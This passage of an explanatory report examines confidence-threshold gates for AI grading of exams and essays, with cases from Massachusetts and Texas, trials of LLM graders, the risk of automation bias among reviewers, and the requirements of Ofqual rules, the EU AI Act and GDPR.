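The department attributed the error to a temporary technical issue without saying what failed, so we can't tell whether a confidence score would have caught it. If the software received garbled text, its confidence might have dropped. If it received an empty file, it could have given a zero with high confidence, which is the correct score for an empty file. If it scored the essays correctly but the scores were later lost or mixed up, the confidence scores would have looked normal.

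The 10% check should have included about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays, if the errors were spread evenly and people checked a tenth of all 750,000 essays. But those 140 would have been only 0.2% of the 75,000 essays checked, too few to change the average agreement noticeably. A rule requiring people to investigate every very large difference, such as a zero from the computer and a six from a person, would have been more likely to reveal the errors. The assistant superintendent suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results.

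### Trials at universities and exam boards

Most recent trials test the machine's grades but not yet a confidence threshold for deciding which ones need human review. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) compared automated scores with trained examiners' scores for 2,394 people who took an English writing test. The exam body describes this comparison as the first phase of its validation, meant to decide whether the system is ready for further tests.

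*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* proposes a more elaborate way to choose answers for review. After an LLM grades a question, the software sorts the answers into random groups and asks an LLM to compare the grades within each group. It flags grades with low confidence and cases where similar reasoning earned different marks, then places the flagged answers that most affect the score near the top of the instructor's list. This could catch inconsistencies that scoring confidence one answer at a time would miss. However, the experiment examined only the grades, on about 28 exams, and did not test the flags or how instructors used them.

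In the trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced unacceptable output on the full set of exams, so the researchers had to split the set into three parts. As in Massachusetts, a school needs to check for software faults as well as doubtful grades.

Grading errors near a cutoff can matter more than the average error. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) used exams from the Indian Physics Olympiad, where one written stage reduces about 350 students to 35 or 40, and a later stage helps choose a team of five. The study therefore looked at rankings and at who would make the top group, as well as at marks. In a selection exam, a school could have people read every answer from students near the cutoff, whatever the model's confidence.

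Exam boards can also use software to check human marking. According to Vretta, an assessment company, the English exam board AQA is working with King's College London on software that looks for human marks that seem too high or too low. With this approach, a wrong machine grade leads to an unnecessary second look instead of a wrong mark, but a person still has to read every answer.

### Should reviewers see the machine's grade?

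Texas hides the engine's score from its human scorers. A second person scores a quarter of the short answers sent for human scoring, and an expert resolves any disagreement. In OMETHI, the answers that reach people have no machine score. In the mathematics proposal, the instructor sees the LLM's score, reasons and confidence, then approves, changes or rejects the grade.

Showing the instructor the machine's grade may save time and draw attention to something the instructor missed. It may also make the instructor more likely to accept a wrong grade, a tendency called automation bias. This is a particular risk with a confidence threshold, because people review the answers on which the machine is least reliable. On the low-confidence two-point answers in Texas, the engine matched the final human score 60% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 69% of the time.

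An invented example shows how much this could matter. A gate accepts 600 of 1,000 grades, 30 of them wrong, and sends the other 400 to teachers. The machine is wrong on 40% of those 400, while teachers who don't see its grades are wrong on 10%. Suppose teachers who do see the machine's grade adopt it 30% of the time and otherwise grade as they would without seeing it.

| | Wrong among accepted grades | Wrong among reviewed grades | Wrong in total |
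|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's grade hidden | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Machine's grade shown | 30 | 76 | 106 |

The number of errors rises by half, but risk among the accepted grades is still 5%, so a school that tested only its threshold would not notice the increase.

The studies of confidence gates described so far can't measure this effect. Those by Korthals and colleagues and by Raikote and colleagues, for example, used stored human grades, which assumes that the machine doesn't influence reviewers. That assumption is fair when reviewers grade without seeing the machine's grade, but not when the system displays a proposed grade beside each answer.

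A school can measure how seeing the machine's grade affects teachers by hiding it on a random half of the flagged answers. If teachers agree with the machine on 60% of the answers where its grade is hidden and 75% of those where it is shown, seeing the grade increased agreement by 15 percentage points. To find out whether this made the teachers' grades better or worse, an expert must grade a sample from both halves without seeing the machine's or the teachers' grades. The school could test the effect of confidence scores in the same way, by showing every teacher the machine's grade but only half of them its confidence.

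Even when the machine's grade is hidden, teachers who know that a pile contains only flagged answers may look harder for mistakes. Mixing in some randomly chosen accepted answers would remove this clue and also provide an audit of the accepted grades. If teachers want the machine's reasons, the software can show the reasons and the machine's grade after the teachers have entered their own grade.

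### Can a machine be the only marker?

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work. The rule is based on the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which Gateway Qualifications quotes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Gateway, an awarding body, applies the rule to all its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges mark themselves.

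How the rule applies to a gate depends on what counts as the student's work. If each answer needs an assessor, a gate seems to break the rule, because the machine alone marks the answers it accepts. But Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* refers to AI as the "sole mechanism for determining a student’s mark", so an exam board could argue that AI isn't the sole mechanism behind a student's total if people marked some of the answers. That argument is weak for a student whose answers all passed the gate. With five answers and 80% coverage, about a third of students would be in that position if the gate accepted each answer independently. The share could be higher because doubtful answers tend to come from the same students. An exam board should ask Ofqual before relying on this argument.

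Ofqual (2024) published its wider policy on AI in April 2024 and updated it on July 16, 2026. In the 2024 version, Ofqual distinguished AI from computer marking that follows a clearly defined marking scheme. On that basis, the text matching at the start of OMETHI might not count as AI, but its fine-tuned LLMs would.

The eAA, a trade association for electronic assessment, responded to an Ofqual update by urging the sector to put policy into practice. It argues that AI should be judged on whether it makes assessment more accurate and fair, not whether it is perfect, because human markers tire and become inconsistent. It still considers human oversight fundamental.

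### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, including older trained scoring engines as well as LLMs. It makes exceptions for systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as software that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies. A tool like AQA's might therefore qualify for an exception, but one that uses a confidence threshold to finalize grades without human review almost certainly wouldn't.

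Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to check every grade, so a system that uses a confidence threshold could plausibly comply if it has random audits, trained staff and a way to switch it off. The provider must also document the system's accuracy, and the school must monitor how it works in practice.

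These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to grading systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2, 2028.

Data-protection law already applies, and it covers the decision about each student rather than the system as a whole. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. A mark on a practice quiz wouldn't normally have such effects, but a final grade that decides whether a student can graduate or enter a university probably would.

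Exceptions apply when a law authorizes the decision, when it is necessary for a contract, or when the person gives explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis for a compulsory exam because students can't freely refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, students must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A school can avoid the restriction if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. European data-protection authorities say that this person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that token involvement isn't enough. A teacher who signs a list of totals without reading any accepted answers would have trouble meeting that standard. Reading most of a student's answers would make the case stronger, though the law doesn't say what share is enough.

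Showing machine grades to reviewers could also create a legal problem. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, machine grades might count as automated decisions if teachers nearly always approve them.

The United Kingdom has since relaxed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more solely automated decisions if people can challenge them and obtain human intervention. The change doesn't affect Ofqual's separate requirement for a human assessor, so an English exam board could comply with data-protection law and still break the exam rules.

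### What an appeal can correct

In Texas, a parent or district can pay to have a person rescore an answer. The fee is $50, according to The Texas Tribune, and the state waives it if the score changes. A fee like this would be hard to defend under the GDPR, which generally requires organizations to act on people's data rights free of charge.

News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas schools sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, puts the previous year's share at about 43%. Among the third-grade tests the district sent for rescoring in 2025, 85% came back with higher scores.

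These percentages aren't error rates for the engine, because Dallas chose which tests to send and presumably picked those that seemed too low. In spring 2024, two human scorers gave the same mark for the ideas in an essay only about 64% of the time, so a second reading would have raised many scores even if a person had given the first one. To separate the two effects, the state could have people rescore a similar set of essays that other people had scored.

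Ordinary disagreement can't easily explain the 85%, since it should lower scores about as often as it raises them. The schools may have sent mostly zeros, which can only go up, or the engine may have been too harsh on young children's writing. Texas could check for harshness by comparing the engine's scores with human scores on its random sample of third-grade answers.

Appeals are also slow and selective. Dallas students didn't get their new scores until weeks after the school year ended, and some thought in the meantime that they had failed. Students rarely appeal a mark that is too high, and they may not appeal one that is too low if they never see their marked answers or their parents don't know about the process.

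A review that doesn't depend on complaints can reach more students. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes an annual check in which experts look for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original scoring rules. For example, they might accept "ferst" when the right answer is "first". In 2026, the check gave credit to about 27,200 students, or 1.7% of the exams reviewed, and no one lost credit. The answers were single words, numbers or short phrases, and the scoring engine had graded none of them.

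An exam body can also use one successful appeal to find other errors. In Massachusetts, a complaint about a few essays from one school led to corrections to about 1,400 essays. A school that uses a gate could do the same if it stored the confidence score, model version and rubric with each machine grade. When an appeal reveals a wrong grade, staff could then find other accepted answers that the same fault might have affected.
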